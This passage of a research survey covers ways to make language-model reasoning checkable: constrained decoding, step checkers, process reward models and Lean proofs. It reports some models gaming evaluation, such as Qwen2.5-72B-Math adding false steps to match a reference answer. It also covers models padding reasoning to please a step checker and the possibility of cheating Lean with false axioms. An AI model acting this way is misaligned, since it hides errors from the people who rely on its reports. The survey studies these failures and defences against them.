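Other graph-based systems add different checks. According to *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, FiDeLiS selects candidate paths partly by relevance, and OntGQA requires the types of things and relations to match, so it might reject a city where the question calls for a person. Conformal Path Reasoning uses statistics to choose a set of paths that should contain a correct one at a chosen rate, provided that new questions resemble the ones used to calibrate it. The survey still treats fitting the question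 as a separate requirement that none of these checks guarantees.

Constraints are more helpful when the permitted set is a list of possible answers. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) compared how well constrained and unconstrained models chose one item from a long list. The constrained models were the most accurate in 21 of 24 combinations of model and data set, and always chose a listed item. The unconstrained models chose a listed item at least 95 per cent of the time in only eight combinations.

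The set can also grow. In *To Know is to Construct* (2026), an agent can look up only concepts already in its memory, but it adds new ones as a conversation continues. This prevents the agent from looking up a memory that doesn't exist, but doesn't ensure that what it stored was true.

### Choosing facts before inferring from them

Another approach is to split each step of reasoning in two. Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, found that models of the time could usually make a single inference but had trouble chaining several together. In their method, one call to the model selects a few of the stated facts, and another writes a conclusion from them. The program adds the conclusion to the list of facts and repeats the process. Suppose the list is:

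1. Rod A is copper.
2. Copper conducts electricity.
3. Rod B is glass.

The first call selects facts 1 and 2. The second reads them and writes "Rod A conducts electricity", which becomes fact 4. With this method, a model with 7 billion weights more than doubled its score on a set of ten logic tasks.

*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) restricts the first call to picking statements from the list, so it cannot invent one. Splitting the work between two calls also helps with process faithfulness. If the second call receives only the selected facts, a user's guess that rod A conducts electricity cannot directly influence the conclusion, though it may influence which facts the first call selects.

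The second call isn't restricted in the same way. In it, the model could write "Rod A is magnetic", perhaps because it learned something false about copper. The program would add this statement to the list, and the next selection could treat it as a fact. After the first step, the guarantee is therefore only that each selected statement is on the list, which may contain the model's own errors.

*Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) introduces a tool called LogicGuide. The model translates the sentences it reads into formal logic. When it calls the tool, constrained decoding lets it write only conclusions that follow from those translations. It could then write "Rod A is magnetic" only if the translations implied it.

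The translation can still be wrong, and the paper says that ordinary language is often too ambiguous to translate faithfully. It adds that models can fail at planning even when every deduction is correct, as when a model working on the stick problem never uses the torque rule.

These experiments used simple facts, but the same limits would apply to a library of theorems. A constraint that allowed only exact statements from the library would have blocked the theorem that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro falsely attributed to Larry Guth. It would not have blocked the model's error about invariant measures, because the cited result was real, but the reader would at least have seen the words "almost every starting point". The system would have needed a formal version of the theorem and the argument to reject the faulty inference. If the constraint covered only citations, the model could still write a false premise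 without citing anything, as happened in one run with the equivalence in Martin Hairer's problem.

### How masking changes the probabilities

Blocking tokens one at a time can change which permitted output is most likely. Before any blocking, the model in the Tesla example gave "born in Smiljan" a probability of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If it gives "New York City" a probability of 0.9 after "died in", then "died in New York City" has a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Among permitted outputs, the model therefore gives 25 per cent to the birthplace and 75 per cent to the place of death. Token-by-token blocking changes this to 60 and 40 per cent, because the choice between "born in" and "died in" is made before the model computes the low probability of "Smiljan".

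The distortion helps here because the model was wrong about Tesla's birthplace. In other cases, a low probability further along may be the best sign that a path won't lead to an answer, but by then the model has already committed to it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) explains that sampling exactly from the undistorted probabilities takes too much computation, so researchers have developed approximate methods.

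Nguyen and colleagues prove that blocking other tokens can't make the correct answer less likely if the reasoning before the answer stays the same and the constraint allows the correct answer. The answer's probability is divided by the value of Z at each step, which is never greater than 1. In the example, the probability of "born in Smiljan" rises from 0.06 to 0.06 / (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.6. Wrong outputs that the constraint allows can also become more likely. The proof doesn't cover constraints on the reasoning, which may block the steps that lead to the correct answer.

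### What strict formats cost

Most evidence on the harm done by constraints comes from formats such as JSON, in which a model must put its output into labelled fields. Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic puzzles. Most of the loss came from asking for a format, which lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Blocking invalid tokens lowered it by another 1.6. Three newer commercial models lost almost no accuracy when only asked for a format. But one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 points on mathematics when constrained decoding forced it to use XML, another labelled format. It filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a statement that it would solve the problem by algebra, instead of calculating the answer.

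Accuracy falls most when a format leaves no room for reasoning. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), the older GPT-4o mini solved about 60 per cent of a set of hard mathematics problems with a chain of thought. When it had to respond with a function call, it wrote the call without reasoning first, and its score fell to 10 per cent.

Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CRANE*, give a theoretical reason why a strict output format can limit reasoning. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of sequential computation before each token. If the format allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to finish all its work before that one token. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no model restricted in this way can solve every case of certain problems, such as deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network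 of one-way links. A suitable model can solve these problems with a chain of thought, because each new token allows more computation.

Their remedy, also called CRANE, constrains only parts of the output. The model reasons freely until it writes an opening marker, follows the constraint until the closing marker, and then reasons freely again. They tested it on two tasks. In GSM-Symbolic, the model writes a formula for a school word problem whose numbers are replaced by variables. In FOLIO, it translates an argument into formal logic for a solver. The percentages for one small model on each task were:

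| | GSM-Symbolic: correct | GSM-Symbolic: valid syntax | FOLIO: correct | FOLIO: valid syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained throughout | 29 | 99 | 39.4 | 86.2 |
| Free chain of thought | 29 | 82 | 32.0 | 57.1 |
| CRANE | 38 | 94 | 46.3 | 85.7 |

The models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B for GSM-Symbolic and Llama 3.1 8B for FOLIO. Constraining the whole output left almost no syntax errors in GSM-Symbolic, but 70 per cent of the formulas were syntactically valid but wrong. CRANE had the most correct answers in both tasks, though its gains with the other models were mostly smaller. With QwQ-32B, the largest model, it scored 46 per cent on GSM-Symbolic, against 43 per cent for an unconstrained chain of thought.

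Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, argue that CRANE still restricts too much. For example, its permitted formulas did not include rounding, which some of the problems required. Their method lets the model finish its reasoning freely and constrains only a final line with the answer. On ordinary school word problems, Llama 3 8B scored 48.9 per cent when constrained throughout, 66.2 with free reasoning and 77.9 with their method. They report that the reasoning was identical in the last two cases, so the gain from 66.2 to 77.9 came from putting the answer in a form that the scoring program could read.

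*Constrained Decoding* compares types of constraint and finds that the most useful were those that ruled out impossible answers, which improved scores by up to 17.4 per cent. If the task was to join the last letters of four names, for instance, the answer had to have exactly four letters. Developers often know what form a correct answer must take, but they seldom know which reasoning will lead to it. Constraints on the reasoning had mixed effects. Making the model begin with "Let's think step by step" is a mild constraint that generally helped, but it lowered one model's score on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, by 6.6 per cent.

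This makes it difficult to hold the reasoning itself to a set of facts. Constraining only the answer avoids most of the loss in accuracy, but the model can still use a false theorem in its reasoning. A developer could let the model reason freely and then require a final argument built only from permitted facts. Readers could trace every fact in that argument to its source, but the model might have reached its answer in some other way.

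## Checking each step, and training on the result

Constrained decoding can keep output within a permitted set, but it cannot check whether an argument in ordinary language is sound. A step checker is a model or program meant to do this by evaluating each step of a solution. Developers can use its results to reject bad solutions or, during training, to reward good steps. The model that wrote the solution is an obvious choice of checker.

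### GPT-4 as its own examiner

In 2023 Arora and colleagues gave a second copy of GPT-4 each JEEBench problem along with the first copy's solution. They told it to find any problems, correct them and give a new answer. The score fell from 35.0 to 33.9 per cent. To see why, the researchers read the second copy's responses to the same 100 solutions they had already sorted by error:

| Solution | What the second copy did | Count |
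|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Found no error | 46 |
| Flawed | Found an error but did not fix it | 25 |
| Flawed | Turned a correct step into a wrong one | 7 |
| Flawed | Found an error and fixed it | 2 |
| Sound | Found no error | 19 |
| Sound | Turned a correct step into a wrong one | 1 |

One of the errors it missed was in a problem about a sensor above a hot metal surface. The sensor displays log₂(P/P₀), where P is the power the metal radiates, and it reads 1 at 487 °C. The task is to find the reading at 2,767 °C. In kelvins, the temperatures are 760 and 3,040, a ratio of 4. Radiated power grows with the fourth power of temperature, so P rises by a factor of 4⁴, or 2⁸, and the reading rises by 8, from 1 to 9. The first copy used a ratio of 16 and got 17, and the second replied that the calculations were accurate.

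In another problem, the first copy inferred |z² + z| = 0 from |z² + z + 1| = 1, which doesn't follow. The second copy flagged this step, but its replacement was also wrong. Overall, the second copy found a real error in only 27 of the 80 flawed solutions. Since both copies had the same weights, a gap in what the model had learned could lead the first copy to make an error and the second to miss it.

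### Locating the first error

Two years later, models were still poor at this. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave six models incorrect solutions split into steps and asked for the first wrong step. GPT-4o found it in 54.5 per cent of 1,002 solutions to grade-school problems and 39.3 per cent of 2,077 solutions to harder ones. Choosing a step at random would find it in 18.3 per cent of the first set and 9.5 per cent of the second.

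Giving GPT-4o a correct reference solution raised its scores only to 63.6 and 43.7 per cent, so not knowing the answer was a small part of the difficulty. A reference may use a different method or number of steps, which makes it hard to compare with the faulty solution line by line. When GPT-4o first rewrote the reference to follow the faulty solution's method, its score on the harder problems rose to 49.4 per cent.

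A model's ability to solve a problem barely predicted whether it could find the error in someone else's attempt. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, which was trained to solve math problems, did worse on the grade-school set with the reference than without it. When Srivatsa and colleagues had it write a corrected solution, it often left the first error in place and added false steps later so that the final number matched the reference. In one such case, the model could solve the problem correctly on its own.

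Long chains of thought are even harder to check. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked the faulty sections in 1,236 chains, averaging 4,418 tokens each, from early reasoning models. The best checker, GPT-4 Turbo, found on average 57 per cent of the faulty sections, and only 37 per cent of the sections it flagged were faulty. Reasoning models were no better at checking than other models. DeepSeek-R1's score was 36 per cent lower on its own chains than on those of other models, which fits the idea that a model tends to miss the kinds of error it makes itself. Checkers generally recognized calculation errors best and bad strategies worst.

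### Judging olympiad proofs in 2026

Newer models are much better judges of a whole proof. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on three sets of olympiad-level proofs that human experts had already graded. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs a model accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects. Guessing scores 50 per cent. The models scored from 76.6 per cent, for the open model Qwen3.5-35B, to 87.7 per cent, for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

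By the same measure, GPT-4's score on JEEBench works out at about 69 per cent, even if its seven objections to correct steps count as rejections. GPT-4 was also judging solutions to an easier exam, so the improvement since 2023 is probably larger than the difference in scores. But a model can score a point on this measure by rejecting a flawed proof for the wrong reason, which it could not do in the tests that asked for the first error.

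The smaller models were at most about 10 points behind the large ones, mainly because they accepted more flawed proofs. Naik and colleagues report that the checker sometimes repeated the faulty reasoning and accepted it, and sometimes supplied a missing argument itself and then treated the proof as complete. One of their prompts uses this tendency to fill gaps by asking the model to repair the proof, then to reject it if the repair was substantial.

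No single prompt caught every kind of error. A strict step-by-step prompt made models reject so many correct proofs that GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 points. The best method tested calls the same model 12 times, using eight different prompts, and accepts a proof if at least eight calls approve it. On one set of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5 to 85.2 per cent, about level with the large models. A small model with good prompts may therefore be enough for olympiad proofs. Research proofs are a harder test, since expert referees in First Proof sometimes disagreed about them.

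### Misses and false alarms

A step checker takes as input the problem and the solution, split into steps. If the solution has to stay within a set of facts, the checker takes those facts too. It gives each step a label, such as "correct" or "incorrect", or a score for how likely the step is to be right. Some checkers also name the type of error and explain it. A program can then accept a solution only if every step passes, or combine the step scores into one number.

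Telling the checker what to look for helps. When Pham and colleagues gave Gemma 4 their list of error types for reasoning over documents, its score for labelling steps rose from 68.8 to 77.5 out of 100. The best model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 81.5 with the list, on steps chosen because they were hard to judge.

A checker can make two kinds of mistake. A miss is a flawed solution that it accepts, and a false alarm is a sound solution that it rejects. Let m be the share of flawed solutions it accepts, a the share of sound ones it rejects, and s the share of the solver's solutions that are sound. Then the share of accepted solutions that are sound is

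s(1 − a) / [s(1 − a) + (1 − s)m].

Suppose a checker accepts 20 per cent of flawed solutions and rejects 10 per cent of sound ones. If the solver is right half the time, then out of 1,000 solutions the checker accepts 450 sound ones and 100 flawed ones, so 82 per cent of what it accepts is sound. If the solver is right only 10 per cent of the time, the same checker accepts 90 sound solutions and 180 flawed ones, so only 33 per cent of what it accepts is sound.

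| Checker | Solver right 80% of the time | Solver right 50% | Solver right 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 20%, false alarms 10% | 95% | 82% | 33% |
| Misses 20%, false alarms 5% | 95% | 83% | 35% |
| Misses 10%, false alarms 10% | 97% | 90% | 50% |

Halving the false alarms barely changes how far a reader can trust an accepted solution, while halving the misses helps a lot when the solver is usually wrong. But false alarms throw away sound solutions that may have been hard to find, and they add up over a long proof. If a checker wrongly flags 1 per cent of sound steps, independently, and rejects any proof with a flagged step, it will reject 63 per cent of sound proofs with 100 steps.

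Running a checker several times and rejecting a solution if any run flags an error reduces misses but increases false alarms. With three independent runs, the first checker in the table would miss 0.8 per cent of flawed solutions but reject 27 per cent of sound ones. However, runs of the same model are unlikely to be independent, so the real reduction in misses is smaller.

### Splitting a proof into modules

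A checker that reads a long proof in one go has to keep track of every definition and earlier result. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, have a model rewrite the proof first. The rewritten proof is in ordinary language but consists of short modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and a proof of that conclusion. Checking then takes three more steps:

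1. A model checks each module separately. It sees the module, any premises that apply to that part of the proof, and the statements of the other modules it uses, which it takes as correct.
2. Another call reads all the objections and decides which are serious enough to matter.
3. The program can repeat the process and reject the proof if any run finds an error.

A proof for a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad included the result that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The checker caught the mistake when the two statements were side by side in one module. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro made the same type of error about invariant measures in First Proof.

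The method's hardest test used 16 solutions from First Proof's second batch, in which the referees had found 24 distinct errors. GPT-5.5 did the checking and could search the web for cited results. In a single run, the method found 66 per cent of the errors, and 77 per cent of its objections matched one of them. When the same model read the original proofs instead, it found 54 per cent of the errors, and 76 per cent of its objections matched. Repeated runs raised the method's share only to 71 per cent. They barely helped the model find more errors in the original proofs, so it evidently missed mostly the same ones each time.

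The difference between 54 and 66 per cent is about three errors. The set is also easier than First Proof as a whole, because Barkallah and colleagues kept only solutions on which the referees agreed, and it has just three correct proofs, too few to show how often the method would reject a sound one. But larger tests also favoured the new method. On 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a known error, it found more of the errors than the ordinary checker and raised fewer objections that didn't match a known error. Both still missed roughly 40 per cent of the known errors after eight runs.

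Rewriting can introduce mistakes or silently fix existing ones, so an optional step compares the new version with the original. The format also helps expose unsupported premises. If a proof for Martin Hairer's question relied on the false equivalence, a faithful rewrite would have to list it as a premise or as a conclusion with no proof. The checker would still need to know, or find out, that the equivalence is false.

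### Training a checker with labels from Lean

Developers can also train a model to check steps, but that requires many solutions with every step labelled. PRM800K, a widely used set, contains about 800,000 human labels on short mathematics solutions. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to get labels without human annotators.

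The researchers asked Claude models to prove theorems in ordinary language and to write a Lean version beside each step. The models received no feedback from Lean, because they might have used it to fix the errors that the researchers wanted to collect. If Lean rejected a step, the researchers labelled that step and all later ones incorrect. In one six-step proof, the model asserted a property of a group without justification in step 5, so steps 1 to 4 were labelled "correct" and steps 5 and 6 "incorrect". The final collection has 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps.

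The main difficulty is that Lean can reject a mathematically sound step because the model wrote the Lean version badly. A second model call was meant to separate these cases from real errors. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5 judge samples of the rejected steps without seeing their labels. It judged most of the steps sound in four classes of error that concern the Lean code, so the researchers dropped every proof whose first error fell in one of those classes. It still judged 13 of 30 steps sound in each of the two largest remaining classes, so many of the "incorrect" labels may be wrong. The dropped classes included misapplied theorems, so the checker may also have seen too few examples of an error that is common in research proofs.

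The checker learned useful things from these labels all the same. The researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B on them and, for comparison, trained another copy for equally long on PRM800K's human labels. Each row of the table has its own scoring rule, so only the figures within a row are comparable:

| Test | Untrained | Human labels | Lean labels | Best commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
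| New proofs of the same kind | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 80.3 |
| Hard2Verify (competition proofs) | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 86.0 |
| IMO-GradingBench (olympiad proofs) | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 85.4 |
| PRMBench (first error in a solution) | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 48.6 |
| ProcessBench (short solutions) | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 84.9 |

The human labels worked better only on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K. For a similar reason, the first row overstates how well the Lean labels work. The researchers also trained a copy of the model only to solve problems. It solved many more of them but was no better at checking than the untrained model, which is consistent with what Srivatsa and colleagues found.

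Another experiment shows how much missed errors matter when most solutions are wrong. For each of 30 olympiad problems, a checker had to choose one of 16 human-graded proofs. Choosing at random gave a correct proof 32.4 per cent of the time, the checker trained on human labels 33.2 per cent and the one trained on Lean labels 35.9 per cent. The checker trained on human labels accepted about 79 per cent of the proofs, although only 30 per cent were correct, so at most 30/79, or 38 per cent, of those it accepted could have been correct.

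### Three checkers on an open problem

Using several different models as checkers should help with shared blind spots. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *VIVA LA VIDA*, built such a system to work on an open problem in coding theory and recorded what happened. In the problem, two parties exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them. The task is to find the largest share of the bits that the adversary can erase without preventing one party from recovering the other's message. Mathematicians know that the value is between 3/5 and 2/3.

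One model searched for a proof. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed any attempt it submitted as a proof, and all three had to approve it. The three runs took 186 hours and cost $5,694. Twelve attempts reached review, and none passed.

Ten of the twelve could not have been approved, because the Claude checker had returned an error or a response that the program could not read, and the program recorded this as a refusal to approve. Even a correct proof would have failed, and the output didn't show the researchers that a checker was not working. Treating an error as a refusal and requiring unanimity were each reasonable, but together they made the system reject almost always.

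The Gemini checker approved three attempts that GPT-5.4 rejected, so with Gemini as the only checker, the system would have announced a solution three times. All three claimed that the answer was exactly 2/3, and Gemini labeled one of them "mathematically rigorous, complete". No expert has judged these attempts, but a solver rarely settles an open problem, so s in the formula is close to zero and almost any approval by a fallible checker will be wrong.

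The reviews also caused a problem after attempts had failed, because the system collected lemmas for later attempts from reviews as well as proofs. Of its 93 lemmas, 24 came from reviews of rejected arguments. One gives a cost of 3/7. That value came from a critique and may hold only under an assumption the reviewer was attacking, but the library stored it as an established result. Provers later received answers that cited lemmas from reviews 174 times. Xu and colleagues did not test whether this led to worse proofs. Garg and colleagues' memory systems similarly lost conditions from their notes.

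### Adding step scores to the reward

Rejecting bad solutions leaves the solver as it was. Training can use the checker's scores to change how the solver writes, and a checker in this role is called a process reward model. In the simplest version, the reward for an attempt is

R = A + λF,

where A is the score for the answer, F is the score for the steps and λ sets how much the steps count. A common form of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

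Suppose F is the share of steps that the supplied documents support, and a model writes three attempts of four steps each:

| Attempt | Answer | Supported steps | Reward for the answer alone | Reward with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 2 of 4 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 2 | Right | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | Wrong | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first two attempts get the same reward if only the answer is scored. Adding the step score gives the second a higher reward than the first. But if λ were greater than 2, the third attempt would also get a higher reward than the first, and training would favour a well-supported wrong answer over a badly supported right one.

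Pham and colleagues tested this kind of reward on three small Qwen3 models. They trained the step checker on reasoning that other models had labelled for faithfulness to the supplied text. Two larger models then measured what share of the trained models' steps was faithful. The table gives the answer scores and one of the two faithfulness measures:

| Model and training | Answers: logic passages | Answers: multi-document questions | Faithfulness |
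|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, before training | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 |
| 1.7B, answers only | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 |
| 1.7B, answers and steps | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 |
| 4B, before training | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 |
| 4B, answers only | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 |
| 4B, answers and steps | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 |
| 8B, before training | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 |
| 8B, answers only | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 |
| 8B, answers and steps | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 |

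Rewarding only answers made the smallest model more accurate but less faithful, and the same happened to a lesser extent in the 8B model. Adding step scores improved answers and faithfulness in all three models, but the effect on faithfulness was large only in the smallest. The 8B model's faithfulness ended just 0.8 points above where it started, so the step scores mostly prevented a decline there.

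### Giving credit to individual steps

The simple version penalizes even the good steps in an attempt that ends in a wrong answer. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a checker to decide which steps get the credit or blame. Its questions require a model to combine facts from several documents, and the data lists the passages each question needs. The checker tests whether each step relies only on those passages.

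If an attempt does better than the average for its question, training reinforces only the supported steps. If it does worse, training penalizes only the unsupported ones. A milder setting gives the remaining steps partial weight, but ignoring them entirely worked best.

The reward for the final answer also differs from the usual one, because the model may answer "I don't know". Let x be the share of questions that the untrained model gets right and y the share it gets wrong without declining to answer. A right answer gets a reward of y and a wrong answer gets −x. "I don't know" gets zero if the documents answer the question, but y if a necessary document is missing, because it is then the right answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on the test questions most like its training data, x was 0.592 and y was 0.163. With these values, attempting an answerable question has a higher expected reward than declining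 it only if the chance of being right is above x/(x + y), or about 78 per cent.

Averages over three sets of questions for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Training | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| Ordinary reward for answers | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| New answer reward alone | 79.8% | 8.8% |
| Step credit alone | 77.8% | 12.0% |
| FaithRL (both) | 82.4% | 7.3% |

In the remaining cases, the model declined a question it could have answered. FaithRL halved the wrong answers compared with ordinary training, but did not make right answers more common. Most of that reduction came from the new answer reward, which discourages guessing. Adding step credit recovered most of the right answers lost under the new reward. With Llama 3.1 8B, FaithRL both raised the share of right answers from 80.7 to 84.3 per cent and cut the share of wrong ones from 16.1 to 9.8 per cent.

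The share of supported steps in Qwen's reasoning rose from 51.4 to 82.5 per cent during this training, while ordinary training produced no meaningful change. The method needs data with the necessary passages marked, which rarely exists for research problems. It also counts a step as supported if the step uses the right passage but draws a false conclusion from it. Gui and colleagues assume that a model restricted to the right evidence will not give a wrong answer, and report that this held in more than 80 per cent of cases.

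### Learning to please the checker

The main objection to training on step scores is that the model may learn to get high scores from the checker instead of reasoning better. Training makes whatever scores well more common, including errors the checker misses. If F is the share of supported steps, a model can also raise its score by padding. An attempt with two supported steps out of four scores 0.5, and adding four sentences copied from the documents raises the score to 0.75 without changing the argument.

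The known weaknesses of checkers make this plausible. A checker that fills in missing arguments, as in Naik and colleagues' tests, would reward a model for leaving out the hard step. Barkallah and colleagues cite work by Dang and colleagues on systems in which one model writes proofs and another grades them. The grader sometimes missed a basic mistake that a whole family of proofs shared. The remedy was to check the lemmas separately, without the surrounding proof. The missed mistakes show that a solver can settle on an error the grader doesn't catch, but not that training on step scores caused it.

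Gui and colleagues also tested two earlier methods that reward factually correct steps. They argue that such methods can encourage true but irrelevant statements. With Qwen2.5-7B, both methods led to more wrong answers (18.3 and 20.1 per cent) than the model gave without this training (16.2 per cent). But both led to far fewer wrong answers with Llama, so the evidence that they encourage such statements is mixed.

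The best evidence against the objection is that the answers improved too. In Pham and colleagues' experiment, adding step scores to the reward raised answer scores in all three models. Answer scores compare the output with a known answer, so a model can't raise them directly by writing steps that the checker rates highly. On school word problems, a model trained with FaithRL only on questions about documents scored 14.6 points higher than one given ordinary training. Padding the reasoning with supported steps also gains less under FaithRL, because those steps can't earn a reward for a wrong answer.

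The evidence on the steps themselves is weaker because both experiments used models to assess them. Pham and colleagues measured faithfulness with two models. One had helped label the checker's training data, and the other belongs to the same family as another labeller. If the checker learned to miss the same errors as these two models, training a model to score well with the checker would also raise its scores from them, even if its steps were no more faithful. A stronger test would have experts grade the steps at several points during training. If the checker's scores kept rising while the experts' grades did not, the model would be learning to raise its score without becoming more faithful.

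A checker can also learn to exploit how it is scored in training. If most steps are correct, it can score well by approving everything. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues therefore calculate the score by multiplying the share of correct steps that the checker approves by the share of incorrect steps that it flags. In a proof with both kinds of step, approving everything or flagging everything scores zero.

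Even a perfect step checker could not ensure process faithfulness, because it checks only the written text. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues cite an experiment by Ananthula and Kumarappan, who trained models to write explanations that convey a checker's verdict, such as whether Lean accepts a proof. The explanations could convey the verdict correctly without reflecting how the model had reached its answer.

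## Formal proofs checked by computer

A checker that reads ordinary language can misunderstand a sentence or fill a gap in the argument without saying so. A formal proof leaves less room for this, because every statement is in a precise language and every step applies an explicit rule. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes such a proof as "exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of math" and the basic rules of logic. This checking takes too many steps to do by hand, so mathematicians use software. Much of the recent work with language models uses Lean, which Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also used to label their training data.

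### A false step in Lean

One JEEBench problem concerns the set S of complex numbers z for which |z² + z + 1| = 1, where the bars give a number's distance from zero. In the solution that Arora and colleagues print, GPT-4 subtracted 1 inside the bars and 1 from the other side, and concluded that |z² + z| = 0. In Lean, the step looks like this:

```
example (z : ℂ) (h : ‖z^2 + z + 1‖ = 1) : ‖z^2 + z‖ = 0 := by
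  sorry
```

The first line states that if z is a complex number and the assumption h holds, then |z² + z| = 0. The word "sorry" stands in for the missing proof. A model has to replace it with tactics, which are commands such as "apply this theorem" or "rewrite this expression using that equation". Lean turns the tactics into a detailed proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the assumptions, the axioms or earlier theorems. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), explains that users have to trust only the kernel. The proof can come from any source, including a model that is often wrong.

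GPT-4's step relies on a false rule, that |w + 1| = 1 implies |w| = 0. The two solutions of z² + z + 1 = −1, which are z = (−1 ± i√7)/2, are counterexamples. Both satisfy the assumption |z² + z + 1| = 1, but z² + z = −2, so |z² + z| = 2. No proof of the step can therefore pass the check unless the kernel has a bug or someone adds a false axiom.

The error affects the answer to the exam question. With it, S would contain only 0 and −1, which both satisfy the exam's first option, |z + ½| ≤ ½. But S also contains the two counterexamples, for which |z + ½| is √7/2, or about 1.3, so the option is false.

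A valid step from the same assumption is |z² + z| ≤ 2, because subtracting 1 from a number changes its distance from zero by at most 1. Lean would accept a proof that cites the theorem for this fact. The step also leads to one of the correct options, |z| ≤ 2. If |z| were greater than 2, |z + 1| would be greater than 1, so their product, |z² + z|, would be greater than 2.

### Propose, check, retry

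A model and Lean usually work together in a loop:

1. The model reads the goal and the available assumptions, and proposes a proof or the next tactic.
2. Lean runs the proposal. If the kernel accepts a complete proof, the loop ends.
3. Otherwise, Lean returns an error message, which may show the line that failed and what remains to prove.
4. The model reads the message and tries again, perhaps after splitting the goal into smaller lemmas.

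A failed attempt doesn't show that the statement is false, since the model may just have written a bad proof. If the model suspects that GPT-4's step is false, it can try to prove that some z satisfies the assumption but not the conclusion. A proof that uses z = (−1 + i√7)/2 would pass.

If the kernel accepts no flawed proofs, the loop can run many times without letting errors through, however rarely the model is right. This is not true of an ordinary step checker. Small error rates also do not add up over a long proof, because later steps can use a lemma only after it has passed.

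The kernel is not perfect. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, mentions a recent bug that affected Lean's soundness, meaning its guarantee against false proofs. A model could also cheat by adding an axiom or by proving a different statement under the same name. The tool Comparator guards against this. According to its documentation from Lean, the user supplies one file with the theorem's statement, another with the proposed solution, and a list of permitted axioms. Comparator can also run the proof through a second kernel, nanoda.

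### Logic without Lean's complexity

Lean rejects badly written code as well as bad reasoning, so a model's failures in Lean are hard to interpret. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tries to separate these two kinds of error. Most of its 15 tasks use a proof language so small that its rules fit in a short prompt. The problems are abstract, so knowing more theorems does not help. The checker accepts minor departures from the notation and reports the first substantive error.

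Models with similar scores on ordinary mathematics tests can score very differently on these tasks. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.6, 91.5 and 91 per cent on a set of 500 MATH problems, where only the final answer counts. On one of the simpler proof-writing tasks, they scored 35, 49 and 94 per cent. On a harder task, o3 scored 22 per cent and o4-mini scored 6 per cent, although o4-mini had done slightly better than o3 on the 2025 AIME competition.

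Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that the strongest of the 24 models they tested are surprisingly good at choosing a proof strategy but unreliable at carrying it out. This supports Arora and colleagues' impression of GPT-4, with a program now judging the steps. Models also often wrote a false inference in a proof and then rejected the same inference when it appeared on its own. They evidently had the information needed to avoid some of these errors, which is a reason to check inferences one at a time.

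### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

Until recently, writing a long proof in Lean took people years. In 2026 two companies used teams of AI agents to formalize two of the best-known proofs in mathematics:

| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Classification of finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Anthropic | Axiom Math |
| Original proof | 129 pages, using much earlier work | About 15,000 pages in over 500 articles |
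| Time | 11 days | 24 days |
| Lean code | 13 million lines | 43.1 million lines |

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems on the way to proving it. They followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof and wrote about six billion tokens. A researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told them what to prioritize, such as finishing a certain theorem soon.

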